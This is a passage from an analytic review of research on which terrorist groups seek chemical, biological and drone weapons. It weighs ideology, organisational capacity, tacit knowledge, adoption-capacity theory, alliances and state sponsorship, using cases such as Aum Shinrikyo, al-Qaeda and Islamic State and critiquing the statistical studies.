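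*Toxic Terror* replaced much of this speculation with evidence. Tucker's project commissioned studies of twelve groups and individuals reported to have sought chemical or biological weapons between 1945 and 1998, including American white supremacists and Holocaust survivors who wanted revenge on Germans. The researchers used court records and declassified files, and interviewed former terrorists where they could.

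In *Historical Trends*, Tucker compared seven of the cases involving biological agents on six traits:

- a charismatic leader
- no outside constituency
- an apocalyptic ideology
- status as a loner or splinter group
- a sense of paranoia and grandiosity
- "defensive aggression", meaning violence by people who believe they are under attack.

Five of the cases were real, and each had at least five of the traits. The other two, reports about the Weather Underground in the United States and the Red Army Faction in West Germany, were probably false, and each of those groups had only two traits.

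This striking difference rests on a weak comparison. The two left-wing groups are in the table because somebody wrongly accused them, so they can't represent all the groups that never tried. The researchers also knew how each case had turned out when they judged loosely defined traits such as grandiosity. Above all, the table gives the share of bioterrorists who were apocalyptic or isolated, whereas a forecaster needs the share of apocalyptic or isolated groups that become bioterrorists. If three of 1,000 insular sects with charismatic leaders sought biological weapons, every case of bioterrorism could involve such a sect, yet the risk for each sect would be only 0.3 per cent. Tucker acknowledges that the cases are not a representative sample.

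Tucker's incident database gives less support to the apocalyptic theory than the case studies do. Two analysts independently chose the best-fitting motive for each of 147 chemical and biological incidents. The most common motive was nationalist or separatist, followed by revenge, protest against government policy and the defence of animals. Apocalyptic prophecy was more prominent among the 33 biological incidents, but nearly all of those cases involved Aum. Tucker wrote that the cult "may be either an outlier or a trend-setter". No other cult is known to have built a comparable weapons programme since, so Aum now looks more like an outlier.

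The database also appears to contradict *Toxic Terror*, which states that separatist groups have not historically sought these weapons. This is partly because the database counts threats and hoaxes, and few of its incidents were attempts at mass killing. Separatists may avoid mass killing but still be willing to poison a particular enemy or frighten a government.

Experts still tend to list likely perpetrators by ideology. In CTC Sentinel (2022), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, Ackerman, Kallenborn and Bleek considered whether COVID-19 would draw terrorists to biological weapons. They judged that overall the pandemic "probably has not moved the needle much", but thought it might encourage apocalyptic cults and some radical environmentalists, right-wing extremists and Islamists. Except for the cults, they included only some groups of each type, so a group's ideology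 alone would not identify it as a likely perpetrator.

### The statistical replies

Statistical studies have tested whether religious groups are more likely to use or pursue unconventional weapons. Ivanova and Sandler (2007), in *CBRN Attack Perpetrators*, found that groups without a fundamentalist religious ideology were just as likely to carry out CBRN attacks as those with one. According to Tishler (2013), in *C, B, R, or N*, this study and an earlier one by Ivanova and Sandler used a stricter version of Tucker's database, which covered only 1988 to 2004 and excluded ordinary crimes, hoaxes, and threats from people who had no agent. Past CBRN incidents had a larger effect on the likelihood of future ones than any other factor they examined. One plausible reason is that repeating an attack takes fewer resources than preparing the first.

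Studies of established organisations have found that religious ideology makes little difference to whether they pursue chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. "Connections Can Be Toxic" found no significant link between pursuit and "the mere possession of a religious ideology" (START, *New study shows alliances and not religious ideology are key to forecasting*). "Breaking taboos" also found no effect for religious or separatist ideology. Left-wing ideology raised the probability of pursuit by less than two percentage points, and Asal and colleagues could think of no theoretical reason for this effect.

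McCann reached the opposite conclusion in two studies of the CBRN Terrorism Database. The earlier one, *The Siege* (2021), found that religious groups were more likely to pursue unconventional weapons, and the result held when he left out chemical weapons. The later one, *Islamic extremism and CBRN terrorism*, distinguished individuals from groups, and Islamic ideology from other creeds. The strongest predictors of pursuit were acting as an individual, being inspired by an Islamic ideology and living in a country with little ethnic diversity. Islamic groups, as well as individuals, were also more likely to pursue these weapons.

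### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement could come from differences in the populations studied. In the invented figures below, 40 of 1,000 violent groups pursue unconventional weapons.

| | All violent groups | Only groups large enough to fight a war |
|---|---|---|
| Religious groups that pursue | 20 of 200 (10%) | 12 of 80 (15%) |
| Secular groups that pursue | 20 of 800 (2.5%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |

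Suppose religious groups are four times as likely as secular ones to pursue the weapons, but religion makes no difference among groups large enough to fight a war. Both results could be correct if most secular groups are tiny and never attempt anything ambitious, because a study of insurgents would leave those groups out. "Breaking taboos" uses a sample restricted in this way, while McCann's sample includes smaller actors. It is unknown whether the real figures resemble those in this example.

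Lone individuals make the comparison harder because studies of insurgents exclude them by definition, yet acting alone is one of the strongest predictors in McCann's second study. This makes sense if constituencies restrain groups, since a person acting alone has no supporters to lose and no comrades to object. It also fits Dass's description of the present threat from al-Qaeda and Islamic State as mainly small attacks with crude agents by lone actors or autonomous cells.

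However, differences in how databases select cases could produce the same result. Databases of conventional attacks usually include a lone terrorist only if he attacked someone, while databases of unconventional weapons can include a person who only planned a CBRN attack or tried to buy a toxin. Combining the two leaves out people who planned a shooting but never carried it out, while including people who only planned a poisoning. This makes acting alone look more closely connected with CBRN weapons than it is.

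Estimates of religion's effect also depend on how anti-abortion violence is classified. Many databases place it under "single-issue" terrorism, along with attacks on behalf of animals. McCann reclassified anti-abortion violence as religious and assigned other single-issue cases according to their ideology, and reports that many earlier findings then lost support. Suppose that a list of 40 pursuers has 12 religious actors and ten single-issue ones, eight of whom oppose abortion. Moving those eight raises the religious share from 30 to 50 per cent. But anti-abortion bombers and arsonists must also move, so the estimated effect of religion rises only if opponents of abortion choose chemicals more often than other religious terrorists do.

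McCann's classification is reasonable, because many of these attackers give religious reasons. But they usually aim to close a clinic, not to bring about an apocalypse. Counting them as religious strengthens the correlation between religion and pursuit, but makes that correlation worse evidence for the theory that religion matters because it sanctifies mass killing.

Including hoaxes in a study may similarly produce a link with religion that has little to do with weapons. Tishler cites research by Rowlands, Littlewood and Kilberg in which a religious motive was one of the features most strongly associated with groups that staged hoaxes instead of serious attacks. Tishler's own sample of 1,431 incidents from 1990 to 2011 includes hoaxes and ordinary crimes, and 57 per cent of the incidents were biological and 34 per cent chemical. Chemical agents are far more prominent in START's data. Anthrax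 scares probably explain much of the difference, since the FBI recorded more than 150 anthrax hoaxes in 1998 alone.

Even with identical data, the choice of control variables can remove an effect. Asal and colleagues suggest that the influence of ideology may be hidden in other variables, such as alliances. Suppose that religious militants find allies more easily because they share a creed, and that these allies then give them the idea of using chemical weapons. A model that controls for the number of allies compares religious and secular groups with equally many allies, so it excludes the effect religion had through alliances. The null result would be accurate for that comparison but misleading about the total effect of religion.

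The sociologist Ronald Breiger (2016) criticizes this research more generally, including his own. He argues that, besides relying on unreliable data, nearly all the studies use regression models that give each factor a single coefficient. That coefficient describes the factor's average effect across very different cases. If an apocalyptic creed mattered only in a group that was also rich, isolated and technically skilled, its average effect could be close to zero even though it was decisive in the case that causes the most concern.

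The results conflict, but McCann's are more relevant to forecasts about small groups and individuals, and those of Asal and colleagues to forecasts about insurgents. Neither set of studies measured whether a group wanted mass harm, believed its scriptures allowed poison or feared its supporters' reaction. A significant coefficient for religion could reflect any of these, or just that many of the most active terrorist organisations since 1990 have been Islamist.

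### Past conduct as a signal

Because stated beliefs are unreliable predictors, Asal and colleagues propose watching what groups do, particularly whether they attack heritage sites, as the Taliban did at Bamiyan in 2001 and Islamic State did at Palmyra in 2015. They reason that audiences have grown used to ordinary violence, so a group that wants to attract attention and spread fear must violate something people hold sacred, which it can do without killing many people. Conduct is also a practical signal because outsiders can observe it, track how it changes from year to year, and use it to distinguish between groups in the same country.

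One objection is that the theory is circular. If using poison breaks a taboo, then saying that groups willing to break taboos are more likely to use poison adds very little. This objection doesn't apply to the statistical finding, because researchers recorded attacks on heritage sites separately from weapons activity and used one year's attacks to predict weapons pursuit the next year. The two could easily have been unrelated. The objection applies more to the explanation, because nobody has measured willingness to break taboos separately from the acts taken as evidence of it.

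The signal may also be less independent of ideology than its supporters suggest. The Taliban and Islamic State destroyed monuments partly because their doctrine condemns idols. Heritage attacks may therefore identify groups with an unusually uncompromising doctrine better than the crude label "religious" does, in which case some of the signal's predictive power would come from ideology. The measure is also broader than its name implies, because the list includes 206 natural sites as well as 832 cultural ones, and fighting over a nature reserve need not show contempt for what others hold sacred.

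The more serious limitation for forecasting is that heritage attacks are so rare that at least 15 of the 23 groups with some CBRN activity would have given no such warning. Asal and colleagues suggest studying other widely condemned acts, such as child recruitment and sexual enslavement. These acts are more common, which would allow a better test, but an act that many groups commit may not help much in identifying the few that want unconventional weapons.

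A group's past CBRN activity is a more direct signal, but it too has limits. Ivanova and Sandler found that past incidents were the best predictor of new ones. But "Breaking taboos" found that CBRN activity in one year raised the probability of activity in the next by only about three percentage points once the model accounted for other factors. Past activity also cannot help predict a group's first attempt.

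### Drones and the need for permission

Armed drones show how much the role of doctrine depends on the technology. Dass (2026), in *Understanding Terrorist Innovation*, finds that jihadist groups adopted drones with hardly any religious justification, although unconventional weapons had provoked extensive theological debate. He suggests that organisations such as Islamic State may have regarded drones as mere tools. Supporters in Islamic State chatrooms did cite a chapter of the Quran, but they did so to encourage the use of any available technology, not to debate whether drones were allowed.

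The taboo on poison, which small commercial aircraft do not carry, explains why chemical weapons needed more justification than drones better than differences between creeds do, since Islamic State used both. Leaders need a doctrine that permits a technology only when followers, clerics or supporters might object to it. Dass adds that groups can often adjust their doctrine to fit a strategic goal, especially once a technology has proved useful. This is consistent with al-Qaeda's case, where the fatwa came years after the group's interest began.

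Doctrine could still matter a great deal for a weapon that most of a movement finds repugnant, because leaders might lose recruits or money if respected clerics refused to endorse it. For technologies without a taboo, analysts can infer almost nothing about a group's intentions from the absence of a religious ruling. Analysts who relied on such rulings for early warning would have missed the drone programmes.

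## Organisational capacity

A group can want a dangerous technology, and find a doctrine that permits it, without being able to make it work. Whether it succeeds depends on money, skilled people, safe space, time, secrecy and the ability to learn from failure. A surplus of one often can't make up for a shortage of another. For instance, a group that can afford equipment will find it harder to hire a competent specialist who will work for an illegal organisation and keep quiet about it.

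Some of these needs also conflict. Limiting how many people know about a project makes leaks less likely but reduces the skills it can draw on. Moving a workshop often makes it harder to find, but it also delays the work. Besides patience, learning from failure requires someone to notice that something did not work and tell leaders who may not want to hear it.

Money is often less of a constraint than other parts of organisational capacity. Dass reports in *Jihadists' Use and Pursuit of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that al-Qaeda set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for its work on crude toxins and poisons. It could probably have afforded more, since a founding member testified that the organisation had earlier tried to buy uranium for $1.5 million. Aum Shinrikyo spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but its biological programme harmed nobody.

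### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing or from a teacher and find hard to write down, is the hardest part of capacity to buy. A written procedure leaves out what experienced workers do without noticing, and it can't cover everything that might go wrong in another room with other equipment. When a novice follows it and fails, a teacher who is present can often spot the faulty step, which the novice usually can't do alone. For the same reason, scientists visit each other's laboratories to learn techniques that have already been published.

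Much of this skill belongs to teams. A specialist who leaves a well-run laboratory also leaves the technicians, suppliers and colleagues who made the work routine, so a group that recruits one expert may gain much less than it expects from the expert's record. A group can also overestimate an expert from a neighbouring field. The head of Aum's biological programme had done his doctoral work on viruses. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the most detailed study of Aum, said biological work needs "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab".

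Tacit knowledge can also be about how to run an organisation. The mechanics of a suicide bombing are fairly simple, but a group has to prepare members to kill themselves, replace them afterwards and keep its leaders alive. In the 1990s al-Qaeda had money, weapons and committed members, but it still sent operatives to learn from Hezbollah before it bombed two American embassies in East Africa in 1998.

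### Adoption-capacity theory

In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz used suicide bombing to test adoption-capacity theory, a general theory of how military innovations spread. The theory separates an innovation's financial demands (the money and other resources an organisation must raise) from its organisational demands (how far the organisation must change its recruitment, training and methods). Horowitz calls the ability to make such changes organisational capital. FPRI's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a think tank's summary of his book of the same name, describes how he applied the same idea to battleships, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, and notes that expensive innovations can favour rich and powerful countries.

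When an innovation is cheap but requires a great deal of organisational change, Horowitz's theory predicts that new groups will adopt it first and that some of the most experienced groups will not adopt it at all. He draws on business research, which found that large, established firms are good at improving their existing products but often do badly when a new product requires different routines. Experts in these firms owe their standing to the old methods and have reasons to resist new ones. A terrorist commander who made his name with remotely detonated bombs is in a similar position.

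The hardware for a suicide bombing can be inexpensive. Horowitz cites an estimate of $150 for one attack. But terrorist training traditionally teaches people to escape and to withstand interrogation, and these skills are wasted on someone who is going to die. Recruiters have to find people who will kill themselves, not just accept a high risk of death. The group also loses a member, and whatever that member knows, in each attack. Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad began with trained operatives and later switched to sympathisers from the community, whom they prepared quickly. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka attacked well-defended targets and needed a high success rate, so they chose bombers from an elite unit.

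Horowitz started with 823 groups listed for the years 1968 to 2006. He excluded groups that had carried out only one attack or had killed nobody, since many of these barely existed as organisations. That left 233 groups, of which 41 had used suicide bombing. He used age to measure flexibility, reasoning that older groups have more entrenched procedures and more people able to block a change. In his simplest logistic regression, each additional year of age multiplied the odds of adopting suicide bombing by about 0.94, so a ten-year age difference roughly halved them. The relationship held when he controlled for groups' motives, some locations and links to al-Qaeda.

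His fullest model allows the effect of age to differ between religious groups and others.

| | Predicted probability of adoption, youngest groups | Predicted probability of adoption, oldest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Religious groups | 61% | 2% |
| Other groups | 8% | 6% |

Age made a large difference to adoption among religious groups but no significant difference among the rest. Horowitz argues that organisations shared practical knowledge through religious ties and that young groups were able to act on it. He does not conclude that faith makes people want to die. He can't separate the effect of religion in general from that of Islam, because 69 of the 75 religious groups were Islamic. Nationalist groups were no more likely than others to adopt, which counts against Robert Pape's theory that suicide bombing is a response to foreign occupation.

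The histories of some groups give the theory some support. The Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland was organised into brigades and battalions like a regular army, and it judged operations partly by whether its own volunteers stayed safe. It did send drivers to their deaths in car bombs, but they were outsiders whom it coerced by threatening their families. Fatah, the leading Palestinian faction, had long experience of hijackings and armed assaults. It took up suicide bombing years after its younger rivals, and did so through a newly created offshoot. The Tamil Tigers were secular, but they began their insurgency just as suicide bombing appeared, and they carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, more than any other group.

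### The dispute over the suicide-bombing data

Andrea and Mauro Gilli reanalysed the data and concluded that they do not support the theory. They object first, in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and in a later exchange with Horowitz, to how he measured age. He subtracted the year a group was founded from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. As *Authors’ Response* (2015) points out, a group that lasted one year therefore has an age of 23 if it formed in 1983 but an age of 1 if it formed in 2005, although neither group had time to become bureaucratic.

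The variable really records when a group was founded, which matters because suicide bombing became much more common. Of the 41 adopters, 18 were founded after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and about two-thirds of the first uses that Horowitz dates fall between 2002 and 2006. Recent groups may have been more flexible, or may have formed in places and movements where suicide bombing was already the accepted way to fight.

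Horowitz replied that the theory's core prediction is that groups founded before suicide bombing appeared in the early 1980s should be less likely to adopt it than groups founded later. This is a sensible way to state the theory, but it doesn't explain his results. The predicted probability of adoption for a religious group is between 50 and 60 per cent in its first five years, 27 per cent at year 15 and 15 per cent at year 22. He counts age back from 2006, so a 15-year-old group dates from 1991 and a 22-year-old group from 1984. Most of the decline therefore occurs among groups founded after suicide bombing began, and the core prediction does not distinguish between them.

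Gilli and Gilli also object that Horowitz assumes every group had an interest in the tactic, and so treats every group that did not adopt it as unable to. They added a rough measure of incentive, the number of armoured vehicles per soldier in the enemy's army, because groups facing well-protected forces have more reason to try something new. When they included this measure, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that most suicide bombers attack fixed targets such as police stations, where tanks are largely irrelevant. Gilli and Gilli accept that the measure is imperfect.

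A capable group might decline to adopt suicide bombing for other reasons. The Provisional IRA may have feared losing the support of the people who sheltered it if its attacks killed civilians. Horowitz considers this explanation compatible with his own. *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings* combines case studies, surveys and experiments to support another explanation, that suicide attackers are easier to recruit in collectivist cultures.

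The statistical evidence for the theory is therefore weak, but the theory's distinction between paying for a technology and reorganising around it remains useful. Gilli and Gilli themselves argue elsewhere that organisational difficulties limit the spread of drone warfare. The distinction also means that a group's capacity depends on the technology. Long experience should help a group adopt a better version of what it already does, but may hinder it in adopting something unfamiliar. A study that looks for a single effect of a group's age across several technologies could find none because these opposing effects cancel out.

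### Aum Shinrikyo

By most outward measures, Aum Shinrikyo had more capacity than any other group that has sought biological weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a cult with about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, some two dozen properties there, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult should hasten the end of the world. The authorities did not notice its biological attacks in 1990. After a release from one of its buildings in 1993, neighbours complained of the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the cult's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. That attack killed 13 people and injured thousands, but it fell far short of the apocalypse Asahara wanted to hasten.

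Danzig's team interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Their report, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), traces many of the failures to the way the cult was run. Wittes (2011) reprints the main observations in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. The leaders did most of the important weapons work themselves, which protected the secret but meant that the project could draw on the skills of only a small inner circle out of thousands of members.

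Aum's hierarchy let Asahara start and fund programmes without persuading anyone, so the cult began projects that a more consultative group might have rejected. But it also gave money and authority to people who were badly placed to judge technical work. Bleek recounts that the cult released one biological product even though it had shown no effect in animal tests. An organisation with a working system for reporting bad news would probably have stopped after those tests.

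A group can lose safe space just because it expects a raid. In 1990 police arrested three Aum leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on the site. Aum took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled both its chemical and biological facilities. Danzig's team concluded that even intermittent policing, or the expectation of it, had badly disrupted the work.

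Aum nevertheless persisted through accidents and failed attacks, and shifted its attention to chemical weapons when its biological weapons did not work. It had years to do this because police pursuit was so lax. Danzig's team warn that failures by such a group should worry observers as well as reassure them, since failures preceded Aum's successes.

Researchers disagree about how far the case generalises. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* takes the cult's failure, despite its resources and motivation, as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is considerably harder than many people have claimed. Bleek thinks the cult's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty, so a more competent group might do better. But the bungling came partly from how the cult was organised. Aum had an unquestioned leader and almost no contact with outside critics, which made it easier for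 members to accept both mass killing and bad technical decisions. If this combination is typical, which one case can't establish, the groups most willing to attempt such attacks will often manage them poorly.

### Al-Qaeda and Islamic State

Dass describes how al-Qaeda divided its work into separate projects. Osama bin Laden supervised the attempts to obtain nuclear material, and his deputy Ayman al-Zawahiri supervised the anthrax programme. Work on cruder poisons took place in training camps in Afghanistan, whose leaders chose their own projects and consulted the central leadership only at a late stage. The best-known camp had only four or five trainees at a time. Keeping the projects apart made them harder to discover, but it probably also prevented the people involved from helping one another.

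None of al-Qaeda's centrally controlled projects produced a weapon. The nuclear effort never got beyond trying to buy material, although the group encouraged rumours that it had a bomb. A former member of the weapons programme who became a British agent said the rumours were deliberate misinformation.

Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme depended heavily on two recruits. A Pakistani microbiologist used his professional position to attend conferences and visit laboratories abroad, but he failed to obtain what the group wanted. A Malaysian army medical officer with a degree in biochemistry took over the following year and was still working in Kandahar when American-led forces entered Afghanistan in October 2001. He moved to Indonesia and tried to restart the work there, asking a militant's relative at a microbiology institute to help. The relative refused, and the authorities arrested the officer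 soon afterwards. He still had his training but had lost the laboratory, protection and organisation he had in Afghanistan, so a single refusal was enough to stall the project.

Islamic State had the safe haven that al-Qaeda lost. After declaring its caliphate in June 2014, it set up a dedicated chemical weapons programme in Mosul, Iraq. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Evolution of the Islamic State’s Chemical Weapons Efforts*, the analysis firm IHS Markit counted at least 76 chemical attacks by the group in Iraq and Syria in about three years. That is more than twice the National Academies' figure, probably because IHS Markit used local news and social media and included reports that a stricter database would leave out.

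Holding a city gave the group's members time, buildings and a local workforce, and the frontline gave them repeated chances to use what they made. The capability seems to have depended on that setting. According to a later analysis by the Combating Terrorism Center, the group used chemicals in attack and defence while it controlled territory, but did not use them in its operations elsewhere. Its propaganda hardly mentioned chemical weapons, which suggests that the leaders attached little importance to them. This evidence is indirect, and internal documents could show otherwise.

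Dass compares Aum and Islamic State using three requirements: leaders who want the weapon, access to materials, and technical skill. He concludes that both failed to mount large-scale attacks mainly because they lacked skill and had trouble obtaining materials. Both had interested leaders, at least for a time. Islamic State made crude chemical weapons part of its operations, while Aum, which had greater technical ambitions, managed this only briefly. Whether a group had enough capacity therefore depends on what it was trying to do.

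### Engineering projects that succeeded

Some non-state groups are more technically capable than the history of unconventional weapons alone suggests. The collection *Designing Danger* (2016) covers Aum's efforts alongside other ambitious projects, including the FARC's drug-smuggling submarines, the private radio network of the Mexican cartel Los Zetas and the tunnels that Hamas dug into Israel. Comparing the cases, Ackerman (2016) concludes that some violent groups are capable of "genuinely impressive feats of engineering", even while working in secret and under pressure from security forces.

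The comparison produced a set of hypotheses about which groups attempt such projects and which succeed. As Rivinius (2016), in *Designing Danger*, summarises them, a complex project becomes most likely when a group's circumstances have changed, its existing technology can't cope and it can't get what it needs from somebody else. The groups most likely to attempt a project and succeed have five characteristics:

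- a taste for risk
- the willingness and ability to commit substantial resources for a long time
- a specialised research unit in a fairly secure place
- perseverance after setbacks
- expertise that they already have or can easily acquire.

The FARC's submarines show how these factors combine. As coastguards got better at spotting fast boats, the traffickers moved towards vessels that were harder to see. A single successful voyage could deliver several tons of cocaine, which justified expensive experiments. Small Wars Journal describes networks of specialist builders, some of which kidnapped trained naval engineers and forced them to work. Kidnapping gave these networks engineers they had not been able to recruit with money or ideology.

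These projects had advantages that a biological weapons programme lacks. Boatbuilding, digging and radio engineering are common trades, so a group can find people who have done similar work for years. An early version can also be useful, since a poor submarine may still carry a cargo and a short tunnel may still cross a border. Aum's biological programme, by contrast, produced nothing of value at any intermediate stage. The builders of a submarine or tunnel also find out quickly whether it worked, and in smuggling the profit from each success pays for the next attempt.

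Ackerman has good reason to treat the five characteristics as hypotheses. Researchers chose the cases because the projects were striking, which leaves out groups that had the same characteristics and achieved nothing. Perseverance and long-term commitment are also easier to recognise after a project has succeeded, because one that ended early will look as if it lacked both. Aum provides a partial check. It took risks, spent heavily, had its own facilities and persevered, but these first four characteristics were evidently not enough for its biological programme, which lacked the right expertise.

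### Trying and succeeding

Money, people and territory clearly affected what Aum, al-Qaeda and Islamic State could do, yet "Breaking taboos" found that a group's size, age and control of territory did not predict whether it pursued unconventional weapons. A likely explanation is that capacity affects who succeeds more than who tries. A group can start a project with as little as a leader's interest, a recruit with a science degree or an attempt to buy something, but it needs much more to make the project work.

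An invented example shows how both findings could be true. Suppose there are 200 weak groups and 20 strong ones, and each has a 5 per cent chance of trying to obtain a weapon. On average, ten weak groups and one strong group will try. If weak groups succeed 2 per cent of the time and strong ones 40 per cent, the expected number of successes is 0.2 among the weak groups and 0.4 among the strong. A study of attempts would find that strength made no difference to whether a group tried, but strong groups would make only one in eleven of the attempts and account for two-thirds of the expected successes.

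START found that the factors predicting pursuit of a weapon did not necessarily bear on a group's ability to acquire one, which only partly supports this explanation. The finding is good evidence that attempts and successes have different causes, but it is not evidence that capacity decides success. Two of those factors, lethality and alliances, are presumably signs of a capable group, so if capacity decided success, both should have predicted acquisition too.

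The small number of cases could explain why they did not. Of the 23 insurgent organisations with some CBRN activity, eight used a weapon. If six of 12 strong groups and two of 11 weak groups had done so, the rates of use would be 50 and 18 per cent. That is a large difference, but a standard exact test gives a p-value of about 0.19, so chance alone would produce a result at least this uneven about one time in five, and researchers would have to report no clear effect.

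How much capacity matters also depends on how success is defined. The record suggests that almost anyone who tries can produce a crude chemical weapon, and if so, capacity will not predict who does. It should matter more for using such weapons regularly, as Islamic State did, and most for causing mass casualties, which hardly any group has done. There are too few such cases for a statistical test, so this part of the argument rests on case studies.

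The statistics also measure capacity crudely. They count an organisation's members, but a project that involves a dozen people depends on who those people are, including whether any of them has worked in a laboratory or can tell the leader that a test has failed. Aum would have scored very high for size. The data also omit Islamic State's programme in Mosul, the clearest case of territory making a difference.

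START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) suggests that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about capability than successful attacks do. A successful attack shows that a group had enough of everything it needed, while a detailed record of a failed one can show whether the group ran out of money, could not find a specialist, lost its workshop or gave up after the first setback. Such records are rare, and the account of Aum exists largely because its leaders were in prison and agreed to talk.

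## Alliances, trainers and state sponsors

A group without a suitable specialist can sometimes borrow one. In late 2024, Islamic State's central organisation sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to the Lake Chad basin to teach its West African branch to operate drones. Dass reports that drone specialists from the basin also went to the Sahel. Another branch there attacked the airport at Niamey, Niger's capital, in January 2026, reportedly using drones for surveillance. Neither branch had to learn on its own what the organisation in Iraq and Syria had spent years learning. If such help is common, a group's ties could matter more than its size or age, neither of which predicted pursuit of unconventional weapons.

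### What passes between groups

Weapons and parts are the easiest help to trace. Iran has given advanced drones to the Houthis, the movement that controls much of northern Yemen. According to Dass, some of the Houthis' weapons and expertise then reached al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, al-Shabaab in Somalia and Islamic State's Somali branch, despite all three groups' serious ideological differences with the Houthis. Horowitz argued that knowledge of suicide bombing spread through religious ties, but groups evidently also cooperate across religious lines when both sides gain.

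Training gives a group tacit knowledge that it does not get from a delivery of equipment. Doctor and Walsh (2021) report in *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use* that Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the Lebanese group Hezbollah placed long-term advisers in Yemen to train the Houthis on larger drones.

An ally may also change a group's view of what is acceptable. If a partner uses a repugnant weapon without losing its supporters, the group's leaders have less reason to fear losing theirs. This influence is hard to document because it involves no shipment or training camp. It also doesn't require an alliance. Dass writes that the drone use of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) owed much to Islamic State's example, although the two fought each other. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, a Syrian rival of Islamic State, also followed that example. If a group only had to know that drones work in order to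 adopt them, it could learn this as easily from an enemy as from an ally.

Allies and state sponsors seem to rarely supply chemical or biological weapons directly. Ackerman and colleagues collected data on 228 individuals and groups that had sought or used such weapons. About 2 per cent had received, or planned to receive, the material as a gift from another terrorist group, and another 2 per cent from a state. Far more made it themselves or bought it from ordinary sellers. The source is unknown in 54 per cent of cases, and the data include lone individuals who had no allies to ask. Still, if alliances encourage groups to pursue these weapons, they probably do so mostly through ideas, advice and confidence.

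### Alliances and unconventional weapons

"Connections Can Be Toxic" (Asal and colleagues, 2012) was the first statistical study to find this link. It compared terrorist organisations around the world and found that they were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons if they were embedded in alliances and based in authoritarian countries with fairly strong connections to the global economy and society. One possible reading is that globalisation brings materials and foreign contacts within reach while authoritarian rule closes off peaceful politics. But the study used a single time period and a small dataset, so it could not follow a group as its alliances changed.

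Ackerman and colleagues' 2014 report extended the work to 580 organisations between 1998 and 2007. Each had either carried out at least one terrorist attack in that period or fought a government in a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. Coders tracked each organisation's ties year by year, using news reports, academic books, government documents and the groups' own websites. They counted joint claims of responsibility, shared members, and both confirmed and suspected alliances, and recorded 3,702 alliance ties and 725 rivalries. Where they found no clear evidence of a tie, they assumed there was none.

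The table shows the change in predicted probability when the number of allies or rivals rises from its lowest to its highest value, or when a group gains a state sponsor. An asterisk marks a weaker result, significant only at the 10 per cent level.

| Outcome in a given year | Allies | Rivals | State sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pursuit of chemical weapons | +26 to +32 points | +3 to +4 points* | No clear effect |
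| Use or attempted use of chemical weapons | +4 points | +3 points | No clear effect |
| Use or attempted use, among groups pursuing them that year | +72 to +74 points* | +91 to +92 points | −45 to −46 points |
| Any pursuit of biological weapons | +6 points | No clear effect | Almost zero |

These ranges are of little use for assessing an ordinary group, which has about one ally. Even 15 allies raise the probability of pursuing chemical weapons by 2.9 percentage points. The predicted probability is high only when several conditions coincide. For example, it is nearly 70 per cent for a group that is Islamist and ethnonationalist, has 15 allies and four rivals, killed 100 people in the year, and sought a chemical weapon the year before.

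Ackerman and colleagues also checked how well the model identified pursuers. They flagged every organisation-year in which the predicted probability was at least ten times that of an average group. This produced 64 warnings, of which 16 were correct, and missed 30 of the 46 organisation-years in which a group pursued chemical weapons. Thirteen of the 16 correct warnings concerned three organisations: al-Qaeda, al-Qaeda in Iraq and Hamas. The test was lenient because the researchers had fitted the model to the same cases. A group can evidently try a chemical weapon without a large network behind it. One of the misses was the Scottish National Liberation Army, a tiny separatist group, to which the model gave a 0.1 per cent chance of using a chemical agent in 2002, when it used or tried to use one.

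Later studies have nevertheless supported the alliance result more than the 2012 findings about countries. In the 2014 models, alliances still predicted whether a group pursued or used chemical weapons, while a country's political system had no clear effect on either. "Breaking taboos" later found that alliances predicted pursuit as well. Alliances were also the only factor that Ackerman and colleagues could link to biological weapons with any confidence, though they had just 13 cases. These studies share researchers and much of their data, so they do not amount to three independent confirmations.

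### Why ties matter for a product anyone can buy

Drones are a harder test of whether ties matter. A group can order a small quadcopter online without an ally's help, so we might expect it to adopt drones with or without allies.

Doctor and Walsh distinguish large, fixed-wing drones, which can stay in the air for hours and carry heavy loads, from small, portable ones like those hobbyists fly. Only a few groups, chiefly Hezbollah and the Houthis, have had drones with the capabilities of the larger type, and they had help from Iran. Small drones have spread much more widely. Chávez and Swed, in *Violent Nonstate Exploitation of Commercial Drones*, date the change to around 2013, when rapid improvements in commercial models made drones accessible to many less capable groups.

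In *The Empirical Determinants of Violent Nonstate Actor Drone Adoption* (2024), Chávez and Swed examined 998 armed groups active between 1995 and 2019. Affiliation with a network of other groups was the strongest predictor of adopting a drone programme, which suggests that access to hardware was not the only obstacle. Iranian sponsorship, a record of intense attacks and involvement in the drug trade also predicted adoption. The study found a broader pattern than earlier writing, which had associated militant drones mostly with Iranian-sponsored jihadists holding territory in the Middle East.

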